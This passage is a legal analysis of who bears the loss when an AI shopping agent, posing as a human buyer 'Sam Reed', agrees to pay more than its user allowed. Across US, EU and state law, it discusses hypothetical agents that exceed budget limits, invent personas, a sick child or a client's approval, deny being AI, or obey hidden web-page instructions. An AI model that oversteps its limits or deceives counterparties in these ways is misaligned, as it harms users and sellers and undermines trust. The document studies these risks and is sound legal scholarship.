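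### California, Utah and Maine

California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, has been in force since July 2019 and is the American statute most likely to apply to Maya. It restricts "any person" who uses a bot to bring about "a purchase or sale". An analysis by the California State Assembly confirms that "person" includes natural persons, so the law covers private buyers as well as businesses.

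Ortiz would struggle to prove a breach, though. He would have to show an intent to mislead him about the bot's artificial identity and a purpose of knowingly deceiving him about the content of the communication. Posing as Sam Reed is some evidence of the intent but doesn't establish the purpose. If Maya had told the software to pose as a man and invent a sick child to bring the price down, Ortiz could prove both. If the software made up the man and the child without her knowledge, she intended neither deception.

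California's law may also fail to cover version A because of how it defines a bot. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) explains that a bot is an automated online account, and the statute requires that "all or substantially all" of the account's actions or posts not be the result of a person. Maya has used her marketplace profile for years, so it probably doesn't become a bot just because software sent a few messages from it. The Sam Reed account in versions B and C easily fits the definition, since no human has ever used it. The law is therefore weakest when an AI writes from a real person's account, which is also when a seller is least likely to suspect an AI.

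Under California's bot law, clear and conspicuous disclosure is a complete defense. The law sets no penalty of its own and names no enforcer. Public prosecutors would probably rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which also lets people who have lost money sue for restitution. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would rewrite the bot law, stalled in committee in August 2025.

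Utah's law is narrower. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a "supplier" in a consumer transaction to disclose its AI only if the individual asks a "clear and unambiguous" question. "Is this a real person?" would qualify. People in licensed occupations must disclose without being asked when the interaction is high-risk, for example when AI gives medical or financial advice. A business that discloses its AI at the outset and throughout the conversation is safe from enforcement. A company cannot defend itself against a claim over an unlawful statement by arguing that the AI made it.

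None of this applies to Maya, because Utah's consumer law defines a supplier as a seller or other person who regularly takes part in consumer transactions, and she is buying just one van.

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits a person from using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. This applies even if the consumer doesn't ask and nobody intends to deceive them. The law took effect on September 23, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026).

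The ban applies to any "person" but protects only consumers, so a dealership could not complain if Maya's software wrote to it. Ortiz is a private individual, but he is selling rather than buying, and Maya is not in business, which makes it harder to call him a consumer. He would have a better argument if a dealership had used "Sam Reed" to buy vans from private owners, because the section doesn't define "consumer" and a private owner selling to a dealership needs much the same protection as a customer.

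| | EU, Article 50(1) | California | Utah | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | The AI system's provider | Anyone using a bot with the required intent to deceive | Suppliers, and some licensed professionals | Anyone using a chatbot in trade |
| To whom | Any natural person dealing directly with the AI | Another person in California | An individual in a consumer transaction, or a professional's client | A consumer |
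| When | By the first interaction | No fixed time | On a clear request; at the start for professionals' high-risk uses | No fixed time, if the AI could pass for human |
| Who enforces it | Market surveillance authorities and, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Nobody named; prosecutors through other law | Division of Consumer Protection | Attorney general, through the Unfair Trade Practices Act |
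| Main penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | Up to $2,500 per violation, through other law | Up to $2,500 per violation | Remedies under the Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Rule on the contract's validity | None | None | None | None |
| Does it bind Maya? | No, but it binds the developer | Only if she had the required intent | No | Probably not |

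### New state laws and the consumer's own AI agent

State legislatures have passed many more AI laws in 2026. In one monthly update, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) counted 13 states that had enacted or substantially revised one. Many concern chatbots, including a Georgia law that LexBlog (2026) reported in May. None appears to require a consumer's AI agent to identify itself to a seller.

An Illinois bill mentioned an "AI agent", but it would have protected consumers who might mistake a business's software for a human representative. It failed, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1886* (2026) has a wider title, which refers to requiring "persons" to disclose that an individual is communicating with AI. It was still a bill in March and does not appear to have become law.

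The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* (December 2023) proposed that a consumer who uses a digital assistant should have to disclose it to the trader, just as a trader should to a consumer. It suggested California's law as a model, but described that law as a general duty to disclose bots. The law is narrower than that, because a person who stays silent without intending to deceive doesn't breach it.

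The institute would prefer to put the duty on the assistant's provider, which would have to program the assistant to "reveal itself". A consumer may not know which traders her assistant is contacting, so she can hardly warn them. The drafters also saw that a duty on consumers would raise the "difficult question" of how a breach should affect the contract. Like Article 50(1), their solution avoids that question because any breach would be by the provider rather than the consumer.

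According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 of the European Law Institute's final model rules limits a consumer's responsibility for a digital assistant that behaves in ways she could not reasonably have expected. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this was fair to traders. The limit is much easier to defend if the trader knows the consumer is using an assistant, because he can then ask her to confirm an odd order.

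### When the law has no rule on the contract

A legislature could make a contract voidable because a party hid its use of an AI. The UNCITRAL Model Law permits this, because Article 9 preserves both duties to disclose the use of an automated system and any legal consequences for silence or false information. Article 5 would not prevent it, because that article protects an automated contract from challenge on the "sole ground" that no person reviewed it, and the objection here would be to the concealment. Article 10 also stops a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because an automated system was involved.

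Without an express rule, Ortiz has to rely on general law, and he might argue that the contract is illegal. Under section 178 of the contracts Restatement, courts should refuse to enforce a contract if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The second test is hard to meet. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer of onions refused to pay and argued that the sale was part of an unlawful scheme to keep other onions off the market. The US Supreme Court ruled that he had to pay, because Congress had already provided remedies for antitrust violations, and letting a buyer keep goods without paying was not among them.

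Disclosure laws also carry their own penalties, and selling a van is lawful. Treating the sale as void could even hurt the person these laws are meant to protect. If the van turned out to be worth $15,000, Maya could use her own side's failure to disclose the AI to get out of the sale. Section 180 of the Restatement prevents this by letting a person who was excusably ignorant of the facts still claim damages for breach of contract.

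The argument from illegality is even weaker in Munich. Section 134 of the German Civil Code makes a transaction void if it violates a statutory prohibition, unless the statute leads to a different conclusion. German courts usually uphold a contract when the prohibition is aimed at only one of the parties. Article 50(1) is aimed at the developer, who is not a party to the sale, rather than at Maya or Ortiz.

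Ortiz has a stronger argument if he uses the breach to support a claim of deception. Silence can count as a false assertion when fair dealing requires someone to speak, and a statute that required Maya to disclose the AI would be strong evidence of what fair dealing requires. A duty on the developer is weaker evidence against her, but it affects what Ortiz can reasonably believe. Once most AI agents in Europe are disclosed as AI, a seller has good reason to think that a person wrote an unlabeled message. The silence of Maya's software therefore becomes more misleading as more developers comply.

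The statute may also help him show that the use of an AI was a material fact, because legislators evidently thought people would want to know about it. But he would still need evidence that he himself would have turned down a buyer who used software.

Consumer law offers more to a buyer whom a business has misled. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer harmed by a misleading practice can seek compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or an end to the contract. The European Commission treats these rules as additional to Article 50. It adds that for a service such as virtual coaching, the use of AI may be an essential characteristic that the business must disclose before the consumer is bound, even if the AI is obvious. A consumer who buys online can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, so she may not need to argue about the AI.

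In Utah, a court can order a business to give up money it received in breach of the disclosure law and can direct that money to the injured individual. A customer can therefore get her money back without a ruling on whether the contract was valid. A breach also counts as a deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Sales Practices Act, which lets a consumer who suffers a loss sue for her actual damages or $2,000, whichever is greater.

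Maine's Unfair Trade Practices Act also has a private remedy, but only for people who buy or lease something for personal use. So even if a court accepted that Ortiz was a "consumer" for the chatbot rule, he could not use that remedy, because he was the seller. He would have to rely on enforcement by the attorney general or on the common law of misrepresentation.

### Marketplace rules and the seller's own terms

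If Ortiz advertised the van on an online marketplace, its terms may have been stricter than any statute. EBay's user agreement now prohibits "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any automated process that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. According to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*, the wording was due to take effect on February 20, 2026. It may have changed less than the headlines suggested, because the old clause, set out in Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, already prohibited robots and "other automated means" of using the site.

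Other marketplaces might allow AI agents only if they identify themselves, as Amazon wanted Perplexity's assistant to do. Either kind of rule is part of Maya's contract with the marketplace, so breaking it doesn't by itself undo her contract with Ortiz. The marketplace can close her account if its terms allow it, or claim damages, though it would have trouble showing that one van purchase cost it anything. Losing an account with years of good reviews could hurt her more than a damages claim. The sale is at risk only if the terms she and Ortiz both accepted let the marketplace cancel orders that break its rules.

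Ortiz might try to enforce the marketplace's rule that AI agents must identify themselves. In *Clarke v. Dunraven* (1897), the owners of two yachts had each promised the club running a regatta to obey its sailing rules. One yacht sank the other. The House of Lords held that by entering the regatta the owners had also made a contract with each other, so the owner of the sunken yacht could claim under the rules. By the same reasoning, if every user of the marketplace agrees to its rule, Maya may have promised Ortiz, as well as the marketplace, that her agent would identify itself. An American court would more likely ask whether the marketplace's agreement with Maya was intended to benefit sellers like Ortiz.

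Even if the seller won, he would ordinarily get damages, and he has lost little if he sold his van for a good price. The rule is more useful to him as evidence, because a seller on a site that bans AI agents or requires them to carry a label can reasonably assume that an unlabeled buyer is human.

A seller who wants to be able to get out of the sale would do better to put a term in his own contract. If he writes, "The buyer promises that no AI negotiated this purchase," a breach entitles him to damages. If he adds, "and I can cancel if that is untrue," he can cancel without proving fraud or materiality. He probably waives the term if he learns that an AI negotiated the purchase and still takes the money.

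A business whose terms prohibit consumers in Europe from using digital assistants could run into difficulty if legislatures followed the European Law Institute, which argued in its interim report that such terms should be open to challenge. Draft wording from a 2023 seminar at the University of Reading went further: any term that restricts a consumer's right to use a digital assistant would "not be binding on the consumer". The institute accepted that some limits are legitimate, such as those on bots that buy up tickets or on traffic that could overwhelm a trader's website.

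A rule that only requires identification is easier to justify, since the institute wants assistants to identify themselves. But a trader that can recognize AI agents can also turn them away or charge their users more. The institute therefore proposed that traders generally should not treat consumers differently for using an assistant. American law has no such general rule, so a seller might refuse to deal with an AI agent that identifies itself.

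## When the user is not bound or cannot pay: recourse against others

If Maya never became bound to pay $21,500, Ortiz has no contract to undo, but he may have lost money on a sale he thought he had made. Suppose this happens in version B, where "Sam Reed" was buying for an unnamed client, and a court reasons by analogy with a human agent and finds that the software had no authority of any kind. Ortiz advertises the van again and sells it for $19,000, losing $2,500.

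### What a human agent would owe

If Sam were human, he would owe Ortiz the $2,500. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who purports to contract for someone else without power to bind them gives the other side an implied warranty of authority. Ham, in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, explains that this liability is strict, so Sam would have to pay even if he honestly believed that Maya would go to $21,500.

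Ortiz needs the warranty only when he has no claim on the contract itself. If Maya's own conduct had given Sam apparent authority, she would be bound, and Sam would have had the power he claimed. In version C, a real Sam claims no authority from anyone. He is the buyer and owes the $2,500 for breaking his own contract.

Sam is not liable on the warranty if Maya ratifies the deal, if he tells Ortiz that he doesn't warrant his authority, or if Ortiz knows that he has none. Ham stresses that Ortiz must actually know, so a seller who should have checked but didn't keeps his claim. CSX lost its case against Recovery Express because it never asked what authority Arillotta had, but that failure would not have protected Arillotta from a warranty claim. If Sam had written, "My client has capped me at $18,000, but let's say $21,500," Ortiz would have known that Sam lacked authority and would have no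 warranty claim.

Section 3318 of the California Civil Code sets the damages at what Ortiz could have "recovered and collected" from Maya if she had been bound, plus the reasonable cost of suing her in good faith. If he spends $1,500 suing Maya and loses because Sam had no authority, he can claim $4,000 from Sam. The rule on costs goes back to *Collen v. Wright* (1857), in which an English land agent let a farm on terms the owner had not approved. The agent's estate had to pay for the tenant's failed lawsuit against the owner.

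Sam warrants that Maya is bound, not that she can pay. If she isn't bound, he owes Ortiz only what Ortiz could have collected from her. If she is broke and her creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, that is only $250 of Ortiz's $2,500. If she is bound but can't pay, Sam hasn't broken the warranty, and Ortiz again needs a second debtor, which software doesn't provide.

### Who warrants the software's authority

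The warranty has to come from a person. Section 2342 of the California Civil Code applies it to "one who assumes to act as an agent", and in *Kohlberg v. Havens* a California court held that assuming to act for someone is itself the warranty. The software, writing as "Sam Reed", did that when it mentioned a client, but software can't owe damages, and no human wrote to Ortiz.

Courts have acknowledged that agents don't really make this promise. *Sullivan v. Mancini* (Connecticut, 1925) quoted a treatise that said courts had "invented the fiction" to give the other side a remedy against an innocent agent. In 1929 the New York Court of Appeals called the promise a "device" for placing the loss on the agent who acted without authority, and held that its purpose must dictate its terms. Since courts invented the promise for that purpose, they could extend it to the person or company behind the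 software.

Extending it to Maya would be circular. The messages count as hers, so she arguably claimed to have authority from a client who was herself. Ortiz would recover the same $2,500 from her as if she had been bound, even though the court had just released her because the software exceeded its limit. A court that thinks she should pay can more simply treat the software as her tool.

The warranty works better when the user is an intermediary. Suppose Maya hires a car-buying service, which agrees to act for her and runs "Sam Reed" as its own software. The service is her legal agent, and through the software it has claimed to have a client who will pay $21,500. If she never approved more than $18,000, the service owes Ortiz the $2,500.

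It is less clear whether the developer of an ordinary app would be liable. Stanford Law School suggests that a provider could be its customer's agent. If a court agreed, the developer could be liable under the warranty however carefully it had built the software. One case gives this view limited support. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of HR software, on the theory that its screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. But employment discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, and the court did not have to find that Workday had promised job applicants anything.

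A court would probably look at what the developer agreed to do. A company that sells Maya a subscription has supplied a tool, while one that invents the persona, holds the money and takes a commission on each purchase looks much more like the car-buying service. No court appears to have applied the warranty to either kind of company when an AI agent exceeded its limit.

A developer worried about that result could disclaim the warranty by having its software write, "I can't guarantee that my client has approved this price." A disclaimer in the developer's terms of service would not be enough, because Ortiz never saw them.

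### Suing the developer in tort

Without a contract or a warranty, Ortiz has to show that the developer committed a tort. He would argue that a careful developer makes its software check the price against the user's limit before accepting.

He could probably prove carelessness. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, suggests as a starting point that AI agents in online transactions should act as a reasonable person would, so that a court could judge the behavior without examining how the model works. No reasonable buyer's agent would go $3,500 over a fixed limit. In California, the developer also couldn't defend itself by saying the AI did it. CPI reports that a law known as AB 316 has barred that defense since January 2026.

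Ortiz has lost only money, and American courts generally don't let strangers recover in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or property damage. This is because one careless act can cause financial losses to many people, who can often protect themselves by contract. Ortiz could have done so by asking for a deposit.

Misrepresentation is an exception. A business that carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's transactions can be liable for the money they lose by relying on it. The software sent Ortiz a message saying that a client would pay $21,500, but under the rules of attribution that statement is Maya's, not the developer's. Ortiz would have a stronger claim against the developer if it had added a statement of its own, such as a "Budget verified" badge beside each message.

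Ortiz could also recover his financial loss from the developer by proving fraud. If the developer trained its software to deny being an AI, the developer intended the lie. But the lie must also have caused the loss, and Ortiz lost $2,500 because Maya had not approved the price. He would have to argue that he would have asked for proof of her approval if he had known Sam was an AI.

Product liability looks promising because it can be strict. As *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains, anyone harmed by a product can claim for a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings. Courts have not settled whether software is a product. According to Geistfeld, judges in recent social media cases treated complaints about the content of information as concerning a service, and complaints about how a platform delivered it as concerning a product. That distinction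 is hard to apply to an AI model because everything it produces is information.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety organization, published a model bill that would designate the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The bill would settle whether those models are products, but it wouldn't help Ortiz much, because product liability also generally covers only injury and damage to other property. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product but has a similar limit. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a sale that fell through.

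Geistfeld is one of the two people leading the drafting of the American Law Institute's principles of civil liability for AI. These principles won't help Ortiz either, at least for now. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* says the project covers bodily injury and property damage, though the institute may later consider whether it needs a wider approach. Geistfeld said in May 2026 that the drafters were dealing with companies that provide AI first and leaving users for a second round. He expects the project to take about a decade but thinks courts will cite drafts before then.

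His co-reporter, Ramakrishnan, would go further. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he urges courts to let people recover for economic injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. In some cases, he would also let a jury find the developer careless without further evidence. If the software had invented a client's approval to keep Ortiz from selling to someone else, that would resemble fraud. Ignoring a budget is closer to ordinary incompetence, so this reform might not cover the $2,500.

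### Developers as "shadow principals"

Each of these claims is difficult because the developer shapes the deal without having a recognized role in it. Lee calls such developers "shadow principals". Stocker and Lehr (2025) had already used the phrase in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, for platforms and advertisers as well as developers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses instructions hidden from the user to make a shopping agent favor retailers who share revenue with the developer.

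The categories of agency law fit the developer badly. It isn't Maya's coprincipal under section 3.16, because coprincipals appoint an agent to act for them in the same transaction, and the developer isn't buying a van. It isn't clearly her agent, because it hasn't agreed to act under her direction. Even if it were her agent, the software couldn't be its subagent, because section 3.15 requires a subagent to be a person.

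Lee would keep agency law but rework its existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to take account of developers. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* similarly proposes classifying the companies that train and operate AI agents as fiduciaries, who must act in the user's best interests within the task and avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest.

Suppose the marketplace where Ortiz advertised pays the developer 5 percent of each sale price. The developer earns $1,075 on the van, and it would have earned less if the software had held out for $18,000. Under section 8.02 of the Restatement, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions. Section 8.06 makes an exception if the principal consents after the agent has disclosed the material facts. If those rules applied to the developer, Maya could object to a commission nobody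 had told her about.

A duty of loyalty doesn't fit a plain malfunction, though, because software that overspends for nobody's benefit isn't disloyal. The closer rule is section 8.09, which requires an agent to act only within its actual authority, and a court would have to extend that rule to developers too. Both duties are also owed to the principal. Ortiz gains nothing from a developer's loyalty to Maya, and a loyal AI agent would bargain harder against him. Making the developer warrant its software's authority would help a seller more.

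Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to Be Agents*, make the more basic objection that an AI agent is hard to compare to a human agent, because so many companies shape it that the duty of loyalty cannot be assigned to any one of them. But a court could give different companies different duties. Geistfeld would do this in tort law, making the company that trains the underlying model responsible for its training data and the company that deploys it responsible for monitoring how people use it.

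Desai and Riedl prefer to build limits into the software and its connections to other systems, and to have an AI agent explain its plan before it acts. A payment system that refused any payment over $18,000 would have prevented this dispute. But these proposals don't settle who should pay when a developer leaves the limit out.

### When Maya has to pay and blames the developer

Now suppose Maya is bound, has paid Ortiz, and has received the van. She has a contract with the developer, so she isn't a stranger suing over a financial loss. Her obstacle is the developer's terms of service.

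Companies offering shopping agents commonly disclaim responsibility for transactions between their users and merchants, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Suppose the terms make Maya responsible for everything the software buys and cap the developer's liability at $100. The responsibility clause doesn't affect Ortiz, who never agreed to it, and Maya owes him the price anyway. But if the van is worth $19,000, she has overpaid by $2,500, and the cap lets her recover only $100 of that from the developer.

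She could argue that the cap is unconscionable. A court would ask whether she had any real choice about the term and whether it is unreasonably one-sided. Consumers can't negotiate terms of service, so the dispute would mostly be about whether the cap is too one-sided. A $100 cap is easier to defend for a chatbot that gives wrong answers than for a product whose purpose is to spend the user's money. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by CPI, thinks courts may be skeptical of a disclaimer from the company that built the AI agent or had real control over it.

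Outdated contract wording may also help her. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that companies still deploy many AI agents under contracts written for passive, predictable software. A clause telling users to check the output before relying on it makes sense for a program that drafts emails, but little sense when the output is a completed purchase. Courts tend to read unclear terms against the company that wrote them.

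Maya has a stronger claim if the developer advertised that its software "never spends more than you allow", because a general disclaimer does not easily cancel a specific promise about the product. She could also sue under her state's law against deceptive practices. In the European Union, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment.

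The Future of Privacy Forum also advises companies to let users confirm purchases, because of UETA's rule on errors. That is good advice, but the rule doesn't cover a mistake by Maya's own software.

### Getting the money back from the bank

Maya may do better with her bank, because a bank can reverse a payment without deciding whether she bought the van. Suppose the software paid the full $21,500 through the marketplace's checkout, and she noticed before Ortiz delivered the van.

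If the software used Maya's credit card, the federal Truth in Lending Act caps her liability for unauthorized use at $50. A charge counts as unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The software had no actual authority to spend $21,500, but Maya had given it the card. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot charge fuel to its card for certain flights, and he used it for others. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that letting him use the card gave him apparent authority, so the company had to pay.

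On that reasoning, the charge is probably authorized even if the contract isn't, because Maya created apparent authority to charge the card by handing over its details. Apparent authority to bargain depends on what Ortiz learned from Maya, which in version B was nothing. Under the tool approach, Maya used the card herself, so the charge is plainly authorized.

Maya can also dispute a charge for goods she hasn't accepted, and agreeing to a price doesn't count as accepting the van. If she refuses delivery from Ortiz and writes to her card issuer within 60 days of the statement, she can withhold the $21,500 while the issuer investigates.

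Regulation E, a federal rule, covers debit cards and most electronic bank transfers. It requires actual authority for a transfer, which seems more generous to the consumer, but a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if she gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she had told the bank that this person could no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable even if that person exceeds her instructions. Maya could argue that software isn't a "person", but she gave her details to the developer, which is one. And if no other person made the transfer, it would count as her own.

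| Can Maya get the $21,500 back from her bank? | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| The software overspent, and nothing else went wrong | Probably not | No |
| She refused to accept the van | She can dispute the charge | No right under Regulation E, though the card network's rules may help |
| She kept the van | No | No |
| She had already told the bank that the software could no longer pay | Uncertain | Yes, if she received no benefit |
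| A thief stole her card details | Yes, except for up to $50 | Yes, mostly, if she reports it promptly |

A reversal takes the money back from Ortiz. If he still has the van, he can sell it again. If he has already delivered it, he has to sue Maya on the contract to get the price. The bank's decision doesn't bind the court, and Maya doesn't owe the price just because the bank rejected her complaint. If a court later finds that she never bought the van, Ortiz has to repay her and she has to return it. Some payments are much harder to reverse. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) mentions that payments in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, can be irreversible.

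### How banks responded in 2026

A bank that investigates Maya's complaint can see the $21,500 but not her prompt. In June 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported that banks had designed their fraud and identity checks without expecting software to act as the customer. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that panelists at a banking conference that November discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software.

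Some large banks have tried to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts, as Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports. Others may have relied on their terms to shift losses to customers. In December, California was examining whether major banks do this unfairly when customers give AI agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

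For ordinary overspending from a bank account, such terms may add little, since Regulation E already leaves the loss with the customer. They matter more if someone hijacks the software. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work The Regulatory Review summarizes, warns that malicious instructions hidden in a web page could trick an AI agent into buying things its user never wanted. Maya could reasonably argue that such a payment was unauthorized. A term that treated every payment by her AI agent as her own would take that argument away, but federal law doesn't let banks make customers waive their rights under these rules.

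At the November conference, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would put the cost on the company best able to make the software check Maya's limit. But the card and transfer rules mainly govern her dealings with her bank, and usually give her no claim against a developer that only stored her card details.

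## What the rules reward: disclosure, supervision and proof

The case for making AI providers pay is that it costs them less than anyone else to stop their software from overspending. Economists of law call such a party the "least-cost avoider" and would usually put the loss on it, to give it a reason to prevent the loss. Rasmusen used this idea in a 2004 article to explain why agency law so often holds principals to contracts they didn't want.

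### Who can prevent the mistake

Rasmusen starts with a principal who saves money by sending an agent, but the agent sometimes orders the wrong thing. Both the principal and the seller can make such mistakes less likely. The principal chooses the agent, instructs him and checks his work. The seller can do less, but he is there when the agent makes the offer and may notice that something is wrong.

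Courts have difficulty giving both principals and sellers the right incentives, because a court usually either enforces a contract or doesn't. If courts always enforced agents' mistaken contracts, sellers could ignore obvious blunders, but if they never did, principals could choose their agents carelessly. Rasmusen settles for asking who could have prevented that kind of mistake at lower cost, and the answer is usually the principal.

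He makes an exception for mistakes that the seller can see. Suppose a shop lists a refrigerator at $400, and a buyer's agent offers $700 to get it slightly sooner. If the shop knows that it is dealing with an agent and that the principal wouldn't pay $300 for speed, the principal should not have to pay. If the agent offers $450, the principal should pay, because the shop can't easily tell that anything is wrong.

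The argument for binding the principal is stronger when the seller doesn't know that a principal exists, because he can't ask about the agent's instructions or call the principal to confirm. Rasmusen would even hesitate to release a hidden principal from the contract for the $700 refrigerator, since the buyer might have had a private reason to want it quickly. Software that calls itself Sam Reed puts Ortiz in the same position as the refrigerator seller.

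Binding hidden principals can also prevent worthwhile sales. Rasmusen imagines goods that cost $90 to make and that a buyer can resell for $105, unless a recession makes them worthless, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. The buyer has no assets and will default in a recession, so the seller charges $101 to cover that risk. A solvent principal behind this buyer would have to pay the $101 even in a recession, but could expect only $94.50 on average from reselling. He therefore doesn't buy, although the goods are worth more than they cost to make. If he revealed himself, he and the seller could agree on a price between $90 and $94.50. So a user with good credit can gain by disclosing that she exists, at least when she is buying on credit.

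Rasmusen sets the agent's own liability aside because human agents often can't pay. Software can never pay, but its developer usually has money and a known address. The developer can also prevent some mistakes more easily than Maya or Ortiz.

| What goes wrong | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who usually bears the loss now |
|---|---|---|
| Maya types $81,000 instead of $18,000 | Maya | Maya |
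| The software ignores a clear limit | The developer | Maya or Ortiz |
| The software offers $215,000 for the van | The developer, or Ortiz by asking | Ortiz, who can't enforce the offer |
| Ortiz types $2,150 instead of $21,500 | Ortiz, or the developer by making the software ask him to confirm | Ortiz if the software asked him to confirm, otherwise often Maya, who loses a bargain |
| Instructions hidden in a web page hijack the software | The developer | Maya, her bank or Ortiz |
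| Nobody can trace the user | The developer or the marketplace | Ortiz |

The law works reasonably well when the mistake is Maya's own or is obvious to Ortiz. It works worst when the developer could have prevented the loss, because Ortiz usually has no claim against the developer and Maya has accepted the developer's terms of service.

### When Maya should check the software's work

Suppose the software has a 2 percent chance of exceeding Maya's limit by $3,500 on each purchase. These overruns cost an average of $70 per purchase. She could review each deal before the software accepts it, which would take $20 worth of her time and catch half of the overruns, saving an average of $35.

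If Maya bears the loss, she reviews the deal and comes out $15 ahead. If Ortiz bears it, Maya would spend $20 on the review and save nothing, so she skips it. If they split the loss equally, she still skips it, because the review would save her only $17.50. Rasmusen makes the same general point about shared losses, that each side takes some care but not enough.

Binding Maya doesn't mean she will review every purchase, and she shouldn't. If the software has a 2 percent chance of overspending by $10 on groceries, the expected loss is 20 cents, and a $20 review would cost far more than it could save. The $70 may also overstate her expected loss on the van. If she could resell it for $20,000, she would lose $1,500 rather than $3,500, and the review would save only $15.

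Who bears the loss also affects whether she uses an AI agent at all. With the review, delegating costs her $55 in time and expected overruns. If haggling with Ortiz herself would take only $40 worth of her time, she should do that instead. But if Ortiz bore the overruns, she would skip the review and delegate, because that would cost her nothing. Rasmusen warns against going too far the other way, because liability for harm unrelated to the agent's task would work like a tax on hiring agents.

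The developer can do much better than Maya. Suppose the software checks the price before accepting an offer. Spread over all customers, the check costs 50 cents per purchase, and it saves $63 by stopping nine out of ten overruns. The remaining expected loss is only $7, so Maya's review would now save $3.50 and she can stop doing it.

The developer may still not build the check. If its terms cap its liability at $100, overruns cost it at most $2 per purchase. If only one affected customer in five makes a claim, that falls to 40 cents, of which the check would save 36. Competition could give the developer a reason to build the check, but Maya can't tell before she subscribes how often a product overspends.

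### When it pays not to look

In version B, a court that applies agency law by analogy may find that the software had no authority to agree to $21,500. Maya is then bound only if she ratifies the purchase, which ordinarily requires her to know the price. She therefore has a reason not to open the notification.

Suppose another buyer is still waiting, and a prompt objection from Maya would save Ortiz $600. If each purchase has a 2 percent risk of an overrun, buyers who spend a few seconds reading every notification would save sellers an average of $12 per purchase. Maya gets none of that money, and once she reads the price, she has to stop driving the van or accept the deal. Until she reads it, she can keep driving the van and still reject the price later, although she might have to pay something for the use.

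Developers have a similar incentive. If Maya ignores a specific warning, she bears the risk, so a developer that wanted to protect its users legally would warn them less.

The rule on deliberate ignorance helps only when something should have made the user suspicious. Estoppel can go further. In *Metropolitan Club v. Hopper* (1927), which Rasmusen describes, a club's secretary ordered supplies without authority for a restaurant company in the club's building. The club regularly received copies of the bills and ignored them, so the court did not let it deny that the secretary was its agent. A user who ignores a stream of purchase notices is in much the same position, though a single unopened notice is weaker evidence against her.

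According to Rasmusen, estoppel compensates the seller only for what he lost because the principal failed to correct him. Ortiz would therefore recover the $600, not the whole bargain. This is about the right amount, because Maya pays for the harm she caused by not looking.

### When it pays to hide the AI

Deciding whether to disclose the AI involves a similar calculation. Hiding it pays if the profit from sales that disclosure would lose exceeds the cost of being found out multiplied by the chance of discovery.

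Suppose a dealership makes $1,500 on each sale and would lose five sales in every hundred if its chatbot disclosed that it was an AI. Hiding the AI is then worth $75 per sale. If one customer in a hundred finds out and undoes the contract, at a cost to the dealership of $3,000, the average cost is $30 per sale, so the dealership hides the AI. Adding a $2,500 fine each time would raise the average cost to $55, still less than the $75 gained. If two customers in a hundred undid their contracts and the dealership was fined each time, the average cost would be $110, and disclosure would be more profitable.

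Ortiz probably can't undo an ordinary van sale merely because nobody mentioned the AI, so Maya risks almost nothing by staying silent. Even a small bargaining advantage makes silence worthwhile. Lying in answer to a direct question is riskier, because it may let Ortiz undo the sale.

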